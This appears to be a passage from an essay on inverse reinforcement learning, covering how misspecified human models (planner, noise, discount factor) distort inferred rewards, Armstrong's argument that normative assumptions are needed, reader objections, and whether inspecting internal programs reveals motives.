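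A different approach is to change how people answer so that they fit the assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a machine learns a reward function from people's judgements, using a model of how people form them. A poor model can lead to a poor estimate of the reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. If this works, it makes the planner easier to know, but someone still has to decide which way of answering best reflects what a person wants.

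### The cost of a wrong assumption

Any practical model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it misleads. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for an observer with unlimited data. Suppose a machine assumes the planner p, but the person really uses the planner q. If her reward is R, the machine sees the policy q(R) and settles on some reward R′ that satisfies

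p(R′) = q(R).

The mistake is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R. The stricter of their two standards counts two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only in the following ways:

- multiplication by a positive number
- potential shaping, which works like a deposit
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

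Assume that p is good enough to identify the reward, up to equivalence, when it is correct. It then tolerates a different planner q exactly when

q(R) = p(t(R)) for every R,

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. The person must act as the model would if it had an equivalent reward.

This condition makes some mistakes easy to judge. Suppose the machine assumes a softmax planner but underestimates the person's noise by half. Doubling the noise has the same effect on behaviour as halving every reward, and halving every reward does not change the ranking of policies, so the mistake is harmless. Mistaking temptation for preference can do harm. A woman who gives in to doughnuts she would rather avoid may act like a softmax agent who loves doughnuts, but that agent's reward ranks policies differently from hers.

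The results are worse for other small errors. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. They find that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee accurate inference if the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities contain any error, however small. They conclude that guaranteeing reliable results in real situations may be prohibitively difficult.

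If a softmax agent chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time, a machine infers a slight preference for tea, and at 49.9 per cent it infers a slight preference for coffee. A tiny change in the policy therefore reverses the sign of the inferred reward. This hardly matters if the person barely cares which they drink, but a person with a strong preference and very noisy choices would produce the same nearly even split.

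The discount factor can also cause a large error. Suppose the machine assumes that a person discounts future rewards by 0.96 per step, when the true figure is 0.95. If r explains her behaviour under the assumed discount factor, so does

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − 0.96 E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ gives any number to each state. Under the true discount factor, the shaping term should contain 0.95 instead of 0.96, which leaves an extra −0.01 E[Φ(s′)]. If Φ is 1,000 for a café and 0 everywhere else, the machine's reward function contains a false penalty of 10 for entering the café.

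A real method might never choose such an extreme Φ, for example because it limits the size of the rewards. The theorems show that accurate results are not guaranteed, but a particular application may still produce them. Skalse and Abate's warning also applies mainly to machines that need to know what people really want, and less to those that only imitate a skilled person.

### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

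Several readers of Armstrong's post thought the missing assumptions were easy to supply. The one who gave the example of the kitchen knife and the sandwich argued that this single fact rules out many harmful reward functions, and that more tests should keep reducing the share of harmful ones among those left.

Armstrong agreed that the named examples are easy to exclude. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out the degenerate decompositions, and further assuming that an apparent preference is genuine rules out the negated account. But he expected many of the remaining reward functions to be simpler than the intended one, so he thought that excluding them all by example would amount to writing the intended one by hand.

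The reader asked why a machine could not generalise from a reasonably sized data set, as it does in other tasks. The reader also questioned how much the failure of Occam's razor proves, since one wrong guess at the solution doesn't make an equation hard. Armstrong may have been surprised because he had expected simplicity to work, but the reader had never thought it was the only obvious constraint. Armstrong answered that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it. He asked the reader to state the constraints explicitly, and suspected that this would get harder as they became more precise.

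Another reader proposed requiring that people do much better than random, as measured by their own reward function. One participant imagined a case in which human actions, through effects nobody yet understands, make a dystopia more likely than random actions would. A machine with this constraint might then have to conclude that people prefer the dystopia. The reader replied that learning with assumptions can certainly be dangerous, but that the need for assumptions is not a strong argument against such learning when so many natural ones are available.

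One commenter suggested looking for trades that leave a person worse off. Suppose someone gives an A and an E for a B, swaps the B for a C, and swaps the C for an A. They have an A again but have lost an E. If they would also give up an A for ten Es, they place some value on Es, so the round of trades looks like a mistake. The commenter recognised that this only follows if the person does not enjoy trading for its own sake.

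Getting from the policy to the intended decomposition takes at least d bits. A set of assumptions that picks out this decomposition, combined with a fixed search procedure, is a program for getting from the policy to it, so the assumptions must contain at least d bits, minus a constant. A page of sensible constraints might be enough if d is a few thousand, but not if d is a million.

But a machine may not need the exact decomposition. If its account were wrong only about how much a shopper would pay after hearing the number 37, it would probably serve the shopper almost as well as a machine with the right account. The reader's argument would succeed if most of the remaining rewards were harmless variations like this, but not if many of them reversed something important. Neither side estimated how many rewards of each kind remain.

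### Using a few examples to unlock the rest

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few assumptions might help a machine learn a lot about what people prefer. People label a few examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias", and the machine generalises from them to rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain a lot of information about what people want and the mistakes they make.

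Without the labels, these texts are only more behaviour. Writing a psychology paper is part of the writer's policy, and a machine could predict every word without treating any of it as true, much as a voter might predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. Armstrong hopes that the labelled examples will lead the machine to treat the texts as evidence about preferences.

In his pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are not enough because preferences and biases are too entangled. He thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias are quite different from anchoring and from each other. The brain also reuses its parts, so that moral ideas about purity, for example, draw on the emotion of disgust. The machine's category of preferences might then match people's judgements on the labelled examples but mix preferences with biases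 elsewhere. A more intelligent machine would not solve this, because the fault would lie in its categories, not its reasoning.

A machine might learn to interpret people by copying the ability they use to interpret each other with apparent ease, but it would first have to separate that ability from everything else in the brain. Armstrong considers this circular because, in the pessimistic scenario, there is no principled way to find the human theory of mind without already having one.

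Sammy Martin, in a comment on *Learning human preferences*, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people are more impatient in their actions than in their statements, and their racial biases may also differ between the two. If the same wants underlie both, a difference means that at least one is biased. Martin thought this comparison might reduce the number of labels a machine needs, though not to zero. The machine would still need an assumption about whether actions or statements are closer to what the person wants.

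### Does it help to look inside?

The formal problem leaves out the internal steps that produce a policy, and those steps might contain the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice could be using in the poker game.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates the chance of winning | From Alice's cards and the shared cards | From how confidently Bob is playing |
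| When it calls | If the chance is above one half | If the chance is below one half |
| What Alice seems to want | Money | Bob's favour |

In the hand described, Alice has strong cards and Bob is playing very confidently. Both programs call, but the first estimates a high chance of winning and the second a low one. An observer who sees only this call would have to read the code to tell them apart. The two programs would act differently in other hands, so they do not have the same complete policy. The example shows how internal steps can suggest a motive, but not that they could distinguish between agents that always behave alike.

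Reading the code only helps if the variables mean what their names suggest. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* combines the two estimates in one program, with weight a on the estimate from the cards and 1 − a on the estimate from Bob's behaviour. The meaning of the first estimate is fairly clear, because it rises when Alice's hand improves. The second depends only on how Bob behaves. It may measure how likely he is to have good cards, but if Alice thinks he is a skilled bluffer, she may take his confidence as a sign that his cards are bad. The same line of code could therefore describe Alice whether she folds in order to win or in order to lose.

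Some evidence could settle what the estimate measures. If the estimate changes in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably a prediction of his hand. It would be more plausible as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning if it rose when her own cards were better.

A variable can clearly be about something and still be badly wrong about it. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue and a partner has to guess the word it refers to. In an example from *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin", but Alice's model of his associations leads her to choose "New York", which is on the coast. The model gets worse with every round. Seen alone, it might look like a device for losing the game. But if it is part of a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, the more natural conclusion is that she is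 trying to understand him and failing. Brain scans might provide similar links in people by showing which brain activity goes with which ideas.

Even a complete wiring diagram of the brain does not label the beliefs, the preferences and the parts that select actions. One commenter questioned whether preferences have to be a part of the brain at all. Preferences might be something that observers calculate from many parts, using a rule that exists only in the observers' heads.

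Suppose, however, that an observer knows that a variable in Alice's brain tracks her chance of winning, and that she calls when it is high. Most people would conclude that she wants to win, but every fact about the variable is also consistent with the negated account, in which she wants to lose and her way of selecting actions works against her. To reject that account, the observer has to assume that people's brains generally steer them towards what they want. This assumption is much more believable than most, but it is still normative.
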